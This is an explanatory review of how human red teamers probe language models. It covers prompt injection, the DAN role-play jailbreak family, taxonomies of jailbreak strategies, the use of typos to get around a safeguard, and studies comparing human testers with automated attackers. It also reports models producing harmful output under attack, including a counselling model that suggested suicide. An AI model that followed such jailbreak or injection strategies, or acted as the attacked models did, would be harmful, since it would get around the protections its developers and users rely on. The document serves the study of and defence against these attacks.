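# How human red teamers of AI choose what to probe, and where their intuition beats automation

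## What red teaming is and what a tester has to choose

Red teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) system means attacking it, with permission, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Most systems tested are language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and write replies to what people type. Some are agents, which are language models that can also act, for instance by sending email or editing files. A red teamer types awkward requests into the system, or plants misleading documents where it will read them, and reports what went wrong so that the developer can fix it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team as a group that simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders can learn what protects them in practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all include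 red teaming in their published safety documents, though practice varies widely and few standards exist.

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to the US military and says red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to test their defences. The term spread to language models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year more than 2,000 volunteers were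 attacking leading models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. A computer-security red team tries to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. CSET calls that practice relatively mature, but the AI version is less clearly defined. Some experts whom CSET cites think that attacking a model through its prompts is more like stress testing than a break-in.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a chatbot never to give away the endings of detective novels, but a user could get it to name the murderer by asking for a school play in which the detective explains the case.

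Developers usually begin each conversation with text that tells the model what its job is. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override this text. For example, a bookshop's assistant might be instructed to recommend only books in stock, and a customer gets it to recommend others by telling it that those instructions have been replaced. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as direct prompting attacks, because in both the attacker is the person using the system, and a single message can be both. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for an innocent user. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI reader to praise the author's cookbook, so that a user who asks for a summary of the recipe also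 gets an advertisement.

A scenario is one test setting with a fixed target system and a fixed attack goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which every scenario specified an ordinary user task, a place where the attacker could insert text, an action the attacker had to cause and criteria for success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the body of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

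A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. In the email scenario, a simple program can check whether the assistant marked that message as read. It is harder to check by rule whether the summary conceals the tampering. For such questions, Dziemian and colleagues used a language model that scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion and passed it only if every score exceeded 7. Of their 41 scenarios, 32 required a pass from both the program and the model.

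The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small, freely downloadable models. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes. A language model judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 2.7%. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

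An automated attacker is a program or model that writes and revises attacks without a person writing each one. NIST describes a setup with an attacker model, a target model and a judge, in which no person is needed to refine a candidate attack. On the recipe page, the attacker would write a hidden line, the judge would check whether the target's summary praised the cookbook, and the attacker would revise the line and try again, thousands of times if necessary. These programs differ a good deal in how they search.

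### Harm, strategy and words

Every test involves choosing a harm to look for, a strategy and the words to use, even if nobody makes these choices consciously. For example, a homework helper might be designed to coach pupils but never write their essays. A tester could try to get a whole essay from it (the harm) by posing as a teacher who needs a model answer (the strategy), and would then type one of the many messages that fit that pose (the words).

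Testers sort harms into categories, such as help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. The scope of a test is the set of harm categories, systems and conditions of use it covers. CSET explains scope with the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about someone persuading an employee to open the vault. For an AI system, choosing which threats to test for likewise determines which tests are allowed and which outputs count as harmful.

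Choosing which harms to probe for is also the choice with the least settled method. Gillespie and colleagues write that red teams began work while design teams were still wondering which harms to probe for. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of test prompts. They argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and measures, rather than discover it. That seems overstated for a leaked password, which almost everyone would agree is a harm, but about right for a demeaning joke or bad legal advice.

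A strategy is a general way of attacking, such as role play or a false claim of authority. Some strategies need several messages, and an attack spread over a conversation is called a multi-turn attack. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in their contestants' attacks, with about four in the average attempt, and attacks that shared a strategy could be worded quite differently. A strategy or wording that works on one model can also fail on another. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for.

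People can beat automation at some of the choices in red teaming without beating it at others. A program given the goal of extracting a whole essay from the homework helper may try ten thousand phrasings overnight, more than any person would have the patience for. But if the helper also tends to agree with pupils who defend a wrong answer, a program whose only goal is essays will never report that. A tester who has watched a child use the helper might think of this problem in the first hour, and would then have beaten the program at choosing the harm, even with clumsy wording. When the organisers of a contest fix the goal of each scenario, they have already chosen the harm, so the results compare people and programs only on strategy and wording.

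Published descriptions of red teaming often skip this distinction. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* lists "manual" among the defining features of the practice and calls it a distinctly human activity, while NIST describes a form of it that runs without human intervention. But NIST's automated attacker still relies on a human decision, because it needs a judge that can recognise harmful output, and whoever built that judge had to decide what counts as harmful. A developer could also ask a model to propose the harms, but that is a separate ability and would need its own test.

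### Making intuition testable

Intuition here means a tester's judgement about where to look next, when that judgement doesn't come from a written rule or numerical score. NVIDIA, drawing on interviews with practitioners, describes testers who sense that the model is about to refuse, and so back off or open a fresh chat with a slightly different approach. If they sense instead that the model is close to complying, they keep trying small variations until it does.

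Under this definition, the claim that intuition helps can be tested. To test intuition about strategy and wording, an experimenter can give people and a program the same target, goal, judge and number of attempts. If the program, following a rule or a score, finds as many failures as people following their own judgement, intuition gave those people no advantage on that task. Testing intuition about which harm to look for needs a different design, in which both sides receive the system without a list of goals and a separate judge counts the real failures that only one side found. Testers' stories about their hunches are weak evidence, because people remember the hunches that worked.

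Human testers can beat automation for reasons other than intuition, such as more time, better access to the system or a notebook of old attacks, which is close to a written rule. Automation can also take over judgements that once needed intuition. Once a developer trains a program to score how close a model is to giving in to an attack, a machine can use that score in place of the human judgement in NVIDIA's example, so a human advantage measured in 2023 may have disappeared by 2026.

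### Two success rates

Most comparisons report an attack success rate, which can mean two things. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose a team attacks 10 scenarios, makes 200 attempts on each, and succeeds exactly once in every scenario. It has made 2,000 attempts and succeeded 10 times:

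- per attempt: 10 / 2,000 = 0.5%
- per scenario: 10 / 10 = 100%

Both figures are correct. If all ten successes had come from one scenario, the rate per attempt would still be 0.5%, but the rate per scenario would drop to 10%.

Real results show the same gap. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, and broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Against Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. The Google model was therefore 17 times as vulnerable when measured by attempts, but not quite three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger contest held that year. Attackers succeeded in over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts,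 roughly 3.4%, although every model failed on every target behaviour.

Persistence explains much of the gap. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, *p* is 1%, and 90 attempts raise the chance of a success to about 60% with no improvement in the attack. Actual attempts are less uniform. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injection attacks got through that model's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would give 38% and 99%. The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that attackers achieve some goals within a few attempts and others almost never, so a single success rate cannot describe them all.

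Researchers have compared success rates based on very different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from 392 responses per goal and the 31% from only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

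Errors by the judge can distort a comparison between systems even when the attempts match. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the judge recognises 90% of the real successes against one system but also counts 30% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured attack success rate will average 60% (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). With a different mix of errors on the other system, the measured rate will be 46%. The results would then rank one system well above the other, although the two are equally safe.

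### Why a clean result proves little

One success, if the judge is right, shows that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and it doesn't require a success rate. Failed attempts, however, don't show that a failure is impossible. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote of ordinary software that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception for functions that accept only a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try them all. A language model accepts practically any text, so a tester can't try every input. It also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same text can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next.

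Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request once might comply on another try. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Their stricter judge found no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with a hundred replies each. The true figure may be lower, because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and a judge that reads a hundred replies has a hundred chances to make a mistake.

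If each attempt in a scenario has a 0.5% chance of making the model fail, testers who make 200 attempts will see no failures 37% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, they will see none 98% of the time, but the model will still fail about a hundred times in a million uses. More attempts reduce this uncertainty only for the kinds of attack that testers are already making, not for strategies nobody tried or harms outside the scope. High scores on a public set of test prompts are even weaker evidence because, as NVIDIA notes, a developer can patch a model against exactly those prompts. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want monitoring to continue long after release, when users and attackers will do things that no tester had thought of.

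## How jailbreakers work, from interviews and from the prompts they share

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people began posting screenshots of it breaking its own rules. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in this way for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). The interviews cover why people attack models, what they do when an attempt fails and how they decide what to try next, whereas most studies of jailbreaking start from finished prompts.

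The researchers first contacted the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, and ended each interview by asking for more names. They stopped after 28 interviews, when new ones no longer added much. The interviewees included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on company red teams, but most attacked models in their own time. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

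The interviews took place by video call and averaged a little under an hour. After the first one, the researchers saw that they needed concrete examples, so they began asking people to share their screens and explain what they were doing as they attacked a model. They analysed the recordings using grounded theory, a method from sociology that builds an explanation from what people say without starting from a hypothesis. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, sorted the tags into 16 categories, and worked out how the categories related to the central activity. One of the interviewees joined them as an analyst. The researchers mostly avoid counting how many people held a view, because interviews like these can show that a way of working exists but not how common it is.

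### What the attackers were after

The interviewees had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others suggested scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and defined it by five features:

- It seeks limits: the attacker tries to make the model do something its creators did not want.
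- It is not malicious, at least by the attackers' own account.
- It is manual, in that a person writes the prompts.
- It is a team effort, because attackers borrow and adapt one another's prompts even if they belong to no formal team.
- It involves an "alchemist mindset", which means mixing things together without knowing why they work.

The study can't show that red teaming has to be manual, because the researchers were looking for people who wrote attacks by hand. The study's account of the alchemist mindset is more informative. One interviewee objected to the word "toolbox" because people know what their tools do, and preferred to describe a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. Even a company red team worked this way. It started with an algorithmic method from academic research, then went "back to square one" for its next targets and collected tricks, as Twitter users had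 been doing for months.

Most interviewees attacked models for fun. Many also worried about what the models might do, and many liked the attention that a good example got online. Some had professional reasons. These motives influenced which harms they looked for. People who played for fun often chose a plainly forbidden or absurd goal, such as getting instructions for evading tax or for raising the dead. Others hunted for security holes, bias, toxic language or false statements. Several were less concerned about offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, than about misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of hijacking any system that takes instructions in ordinary language.

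At least one interviewee found a harm without looking for it. While testing a counselling model, they described some everyday problems to it, and the model suggested suicide. An automated attacker that only tried to get past the model's refusals would have missed this, though a program that simulated ordinary users might have found it.

### Twelve strategies

Inie and colleagues sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They list one technique, using symbols that mark the end of a text, under two strategies, so there are 34 distinct techniques.

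| Group | Strategy | What the attacker does | Techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Code and encode | Puts the request or the answer into program code or an encoding | 7 |
| Language | Prompt injection | Types text that passes for an instruction from the system | 3 |
| Language | Stylizing | Changes the tone, wording or capitals, or adds examples | 5 |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation | Distracts the model, escalates in small steps or pleads good intentions | 3 |
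| Rhetoric | Socratic questioning | Asks naive questions that hint at a group of people, to bring out bias | 2 |
| Possible worlds | Emulation | Has the model imitate a computer on which anything works | 1 |
| Possible worlds | World building | Describes a world or an emergency in which the answer would be acceptable | 2 |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Asks for a poem, a game or a forum post | 3 |
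| Fictionalizing | Re-storying | Continues a story in a way that changes its purpose | 1 |
| Fictionalizing | Role play | Gives the model or the attacker a part to play | 3 |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Asks for new replies, starts again or makes the model's word choice more random | 3 |
| Stratagems | Meta-prompting | Asks the model itself for ideas about how to attack it | 2 |

The language strategies mostly exploit differences between how a model and a person read. A model may understand an encoded request that few people could read at sight, even though its safety training consisted mainly of ordinary sentences. With the rhetorical strategies, the attacker treats the model much like a person. One interviewee wrote his instructions as if for a diligent person with a high school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions.

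Possible worlds and fictionalizing both rely on make-believe. An attacker using possible worlds invents a setting with different ethics or physics, while one using fictionalizing borrows a genre or character found in the model's training data. Re-storying is the least mechanical of these strategies. One interviewee recalled a safety check in which the model had to play a named person who monitored incoming requests. An attacker could get past it by continuing the story so that the monitor died of a heart attack.

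Some of these strategies, such as asking for new replies, need little from a person. One interviewee looked for bias by listing 10 or 20 ways of attacking, listing sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age, and testing every combination. That method is practically a program already, and the human judgement goes into writing the two lists. By contrast, someone had to notice that the safety check was itself a story before they could kill off the monitor.

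### What prompts the next move

The fullest account of a session comes from an interviewee who had tried several times to make a model explain how to turn the world into paper clips, an idea from an old thought experiment about AI. He usually began by asking how to get as many paper clips as possible, and the model would suggest something sensible, such as building a factory and marketing the product. Each time it answered, he asked how to get even more, perhaps a thousand or a million tons, and it kept giving advice. It usually wouldn't explain how to convert all matter on Earth into paper clips until he had pressed it further.

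The same man said he told a model that he was trying to do the right thing. He thought this might be reverse psychology, and said it seemed to have worked.

Another interviewee had found that once werewolves appear in a story, the model keeps including them, so he deleted the conversation back to a point before they appeared. One asked the model to compare its reply with what he had wanted and to suggest what he could have asked for. One read each result for faults and traced each one to an unclear instruction. Sometimes people changed their goal. A man who couldn't get a fight scene between two fictional characters asked for a scene in which they discussed their feelings, and liked that better.

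Inie and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner experiments and adjusts while working. The interviewees spoke of intuition, and one described "snap judgments about what techniques will work". But the paper-clip method can be written down as a rule that a program could follow: ask for a little more after every answer, and stop at the goal. A rule for the fight scene would be much harder to write, because the attacker had to recognise that something he hadn't asked for was worth having.

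Escalation, or moving gradually from a harmless question to a forbidden one, does not always work either. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Don't Listen To Me* after a participant in their study suggested it. In their limited test, it failed halfway, when the requests became more openly malicious. Developers have little reason to train a model against silly goals such as paper clips, so success with one may be weak evidence that a method would work for a dangerous goal.

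### What the interviews leave out

Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, so nobody can calculate what share of their attempts worked. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess". One interviewee, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, couldn't think of a time when his group had failed, but people easily forget failures. Inie and colleagues did not measure success themselves, and the interviewees disagreed about what it meant. Professionals wanted to find ways a model fails, whereas hobbyists often just wanted it to do what they asked.

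The sample also over-represents people who posted a lot. It probably leaves out people who attacked models without posting about it, or who tried for an afternoon and gave up.

The models were early ones, and attacks were already becoming ineffective during the interviews. One interviewee had heard that the classic form of prompt injection, less than a year old, didn't seem to work at all against Anthropic's model. By the time the study appeared, many of the techniques people had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. Inie and colleagues argue that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies, and note that later classifications of jailbreaks overlap heavily with theirs. This overlap is good evidence that their list still describes what attackers do, though it doesn't show that any of the strategies still succeed.

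### Shared prompts and how long they lasted

Collections of prompts provide some of the missing numbers, although a posted prompt doesn't show the failed drafts that came before it. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them, or about 9%, as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

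Most sharers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific sharer refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer targets.

Much of what people shared was copied. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts that could be turned into one another by changing few characters. Only 11 of the 131 groups contained nine or more prompts. The oldest of these large groups descends from DAN, short for "do anything now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character who ignores the rules. Its earliest appearance in their data was on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and a month later variants were appearing on other forums. A small group typically came from two accounts and disappeared within about six weeks.

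Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from similar places and sorted them by strategy. Most of them (359, or 80%) asked the model to play a role or simulate a different AI. To find out which parts of a prompt mattered, they took one that worked on three models and altered it piece by piece. Renaming the characters made the least difference. Removing the statements that the character had no ethics, or that it must never refuse, cut the success rate by almost half. Many DAN variants differ only in the character's name, so much of the variety on the forums probably had little effect on whether the prompts worked.

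The attackers may also have misjudged how much length helped. Shared jailbreaks grew longer from month to month and averaged one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Yet Shen and colleagues found that length had no statistically significant effect on success, and Yu and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.2.

Still, the prompts were effective for most of 2023. Shen and colleagues tested five from each of the 11 large groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy covered, asking each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 tests. Against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks got an answer 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for the same questions asked plainly. The effect varied widely by harm category. Success rose from 5.3% to 51.7% for illegal activity but fell from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying, because the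 model already answered most lobbying questions and some of the jailbreaks made it less likely to answer.

In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate of the same jailbreaks dropped to 10.3%. Questions asked without a jailbreak still succeeded 41.6% of the time, so on average an attacker would have done better without one. The new version even refused to add one and one when the request included one of these jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard that reacts to the jailbreak regardless of the question.

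The safeguard was easy to get around. When the researchers used a program to add typing errors to 10% of the words, the most effective prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. A crude program could therefore vary the wording of a strategy that a person had thought of. Three prompts from the small groups also kept success rates above 80% without any changes. Shen and colleagues don't say why, but a developer who blocks widely shared attacks may easily miss those only a few people know.

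Prompts from one of the large groups took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because the group's users had asked one another not to post them in public. Any collection made from open forums will therefore underrepresent the attacks their owners valued most. Yu and colleagues also discarded prompts that forum users had voted down, which makes it even harder to learn how often a new idea fails.

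### Beginners and experts

Yu and colleagues also watched people create jailbreaks from scratch. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or below counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Nobody saw an example jailbreak beforehand.

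Thirty-nine novices and 11 experts started by simply asking for the story, and the model refused every time. About half of the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which didn't work either. Many novices later came up with disguises and role play on their own. The experts skipped much of this, and most of them (41) imitated known jailbreaks to some degree, often using the same keywords and names for the imaginary AI.

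The experts tended to get more detailed stories and to succeed more often, but the researchers judged the novices' prompts to be more varied. The researchers suggest this was because the novices had fewer existing examples in mind. The result is useful for anyone putting together a test team, but the participants rated their own expertise, there was only one task, and the researchers judged variety by reading the prompts, without counting how many different ideas each group had. Part of the experts' advantage may have come from remembering old prompts, and a program can store far more of those than a person can.

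Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the participants' best results, though with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Automation did much better when it worked alone on the participants' failed prompts. Yu and colleagues gave 766 of these to a program that rewrote each one up to 100 times, and 729 of them produced a fake news story. The 37 that never worked were bare requests of a sentence or two, with no fiction or disguise for the program to build on.

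### New attacks or new combinations

Yu and colleagues called one of the novices' patterns new. It presents the forbidden request as a way to protect someone, for instance by claiming that the user is in danger. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed story. But the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had already described using emergencies in which someone would get hurt unless the model helped. The novices may well have thought of the idea independently.

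For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions searched for jailbreak tactics in two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been told to attack anything. They began with messages from conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as harmful, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful reply from a model with only light safety training. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled known tactics across the whole set and described any that seemed new. It recorded 105,438 uses, about six per message. After the researchers merged similar descriptions, 5,688 distinct tactics remained.

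That number depends on how readily GPT-4 called a tactic new and on how similar two descriptions had to be before the researchers merged them, so it doesn't show that users invented thousands of ways to attack a model. For example, *WildTeaming at Scale* presents hiding a harmful request in humour as a new tactic, yet Yu and colleagues had listed a "joking pretext" among their ten patterns three months earlier. An attack is much more likely to look original when it is sorted into several thousand labels than into ten.

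The figure of six tactics per message is more useful because it suggests that a typical jailbreak combines several tactics. The researchers applied the same labelling to 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attacker of the time, and found an average of 4.6 tactics per prompt. The PAIR prompts contained only 162 distinct tactics in total, but comparing totals is unfair because the jailbreakers' sample was 40 times as large.

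People who attacked models more recently also mixed techniques. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack a small Italian model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of them succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation by technique, using a classification that combined earlier ones, and most conversations received more than one label. Role play was the most common technique, appearing 331 times in combined attacks. Students succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations when they used no technique, compared with 7 of 22 when they used a DAN prompt, which was old and well known by then.

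However, the design made recombination likely, because two hours is little time to invent anything. Giarrusso and colleagues also started from techniques in the literature and adjusted the list as they read the conversations, so they could easily have classified a new idea as an existing technique. A better test would freeze a list of techniques at some date, give it to coders who don't know when each attack was written, and count the later attacks that fit nothing on the list.

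Attacks can also be compared by measuring activity inside the model, which doesn't depend on how people label them. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, recorded this activity at the point where a model begins its reply, which is largely where refusal or compliance is determined. Families of jailbreaks that looked different as text overlapped substantially in this activity. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, likewise found signs that different kinds of jailbreak may work through similar internal mechanisms. If so, two attackers with quite different ideas can be exploiting the same weakness, and the second idea is less useful than it seems to a developer trying to fix it.

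On this evidence, most of what jailbreakers do is recombine existing techniques. Sometimes a change in the models makes an old technique more effective. One technique from the interviews was to give the model examples to continue. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Giarrusso and colleagues include in their classification, extends this by filling a prompt with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It needs a model that accepts very long prompts, so it would have been of little use to attackers in 2022. A tester who knew both the old technique and the new model had a reason to try it. That is still a human contribution, though a program with a good list of old techniques could have tried it too.

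Strong attacks on today's safeguards seem to come from a narrower group than the forum users of 2023. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic assembled 28 jailbreaks to measure how much jailbreaking reduces a model's abilities. They took some from academic papers, but most came from experienced red teamers who had attacked safeguards in actual use. These included outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, and specialists at the British and American government institutes for AI safety. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, and some combined several strategies. The interviewees of 2022 had already used simple encodings, but the ciphers in these jailbreaks were far more elaborate.

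The 28 are a chosen sample, so they can't show what share of all strong attacks comes from experienced people. Zhu and colleagues needed jailbreaks they could apply to any question by filling in a template, which would rule out an attack like the paper-clip conversation, where each message depends on the last reply. They also tested an attack that a program had refined by trial and error against the safeguards, which they call the strongest now available.

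## What paid testers find under different instructions

People who jailbreak models for fun set their own goals, but paid testers usually work from written instructions that determine part of what they look for. Some instructions let testers choose the harm, while others specify even which group of people testers should try to make the model insult.

### Testers who chose their own topics

An early exercise at Anthropic let testers choose almost freely what to probe. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked the company's models. The instructions told them to "make the AI behave badly", gave a few example topics and encouraged them to make up their own. Workers had to keep to one topic per conversation and write down their plan before starting. After each message they saw two replies and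 picked the more harmful one. Most conversations ended within four exchanges. Workers then rated each attack's success from 0 to 4.

The workers made 38,961 attacks on 12 models, covering four types in three sizes each. One type had no explicit safety measure, and the other three each had a different one. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but other people often disagreed with those ratings. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

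Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects the ideas of a small group. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some responded by asking for insults about one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult, which a short script could have done.

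The reviewers also labelled the 1,000 conversations by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Several of these are close to the examples in the instructions, one of which suggested asking the model about people from different cultures. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were much rarer. The reviewers often chose "other", so the list of 20 topics didn't cover a good deal of what the workers tried.

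Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for a harmful program, although the models had learned from Python code, among other things. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept these vague to encourage creativity, and they say it is unclear how to strike the right balance. The crowdworkers' tens of thousands of attempts also included no role-play attacks, which ask the model to play a malevolent character. A few Anthropic staff, who knew the models better or just had different habits, found in informal testing that such attacks could get harmful replies. Within about a year, role play was the most common strategy in the jailbreaks people shared online.

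### Testers who received a target

Researchers at Google took nearly the opposite approach in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), using a program to write separate instructions for each conversation. The program filled in a template with a rule the model should break, how aggressively to attack, and a type of use to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also named a group by race, gender or both. Testers still chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 of them held 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each, with one of Google's models. The researchers paid them by the hour, so they had no reason to rush.

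To see what this changed, Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of their conversations with Anthropic's, with those from the 2023 DEF CON contest, and with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model did something undesirable. They converted each conversation into numbers representing its meaning, used a program to group similar ones into 20 clusters, and named the clusters by reading them. The table shows what share of each sample fell into four of the clusters, calculated from the published counts.

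| Sample | Gender and race bias | Help with malicious acts | Passwords and account security | Advice and recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 3.7% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| STAR, 2024 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Flagged by users, 2023 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 30.1% |

STAR's testers concentrated on bias because their instructions told them to. The testers at Anthropic and DEF CON had more freedom, but each group still concentrated on a different area. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones. The comparison is rough, since the exercises used different models and ran in different years, but it suggests that giving testers freedom isn't enough to get them to cover the range of possible harms.

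The last column is more worrying for all three exercises, because nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, which red teamers hardly touched. Users may have flagged some of those answers for being useless rather than harmful. Still, testers who are trying to make a model break a rule may never ask it the kinds of questions people ask every day.

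Detailed instructions also let the researchers check whether some combinations of race and gender did worse than others, because the program had combined the two at random. Neither race nor gender made a significant difference alone, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers relying on intuition in an open exercise could easily have missed this, because someone would have had to suspect it and then run enough conversations to check.

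The approach becomes expensive as the number of combinations grows, and testers can keep only a limited number of requirements in mind. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such tight instructions. They suggest giving specialists the generated instructions as starting points.

### Innocent requests that produce harmful pictures

Another way to direct testers is to restrict the kind of attack and leave the subject open. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) asked unpaid volunteers to find innocent-looking prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. The volunteers competed for leaderboard places and a chance to publish. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. For each prompt, they saw up to 12 pictures from five models,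 without knowing which model had made which. They submitted about 1,500 prompt-picture pairs, and five professional raters checked each pair.

Many participants described things that look like blood, such as ketchup, red paint or grape juice. Others exploited the models' trouble with negation. A request for a minor injury with nothing gory, for example, could produce a bloody picture. In half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular attack, which suited the organisers because they wanted failures that users might run into by accident. When the researchers read the participants' descriptions, they found two kinds of attack missing from their list. One was word play, including the use of negation. The other exploited gaps in the models' knowledge of a religion, culture or history, for instance by asking for pictures of people doing things that their faith forbids.

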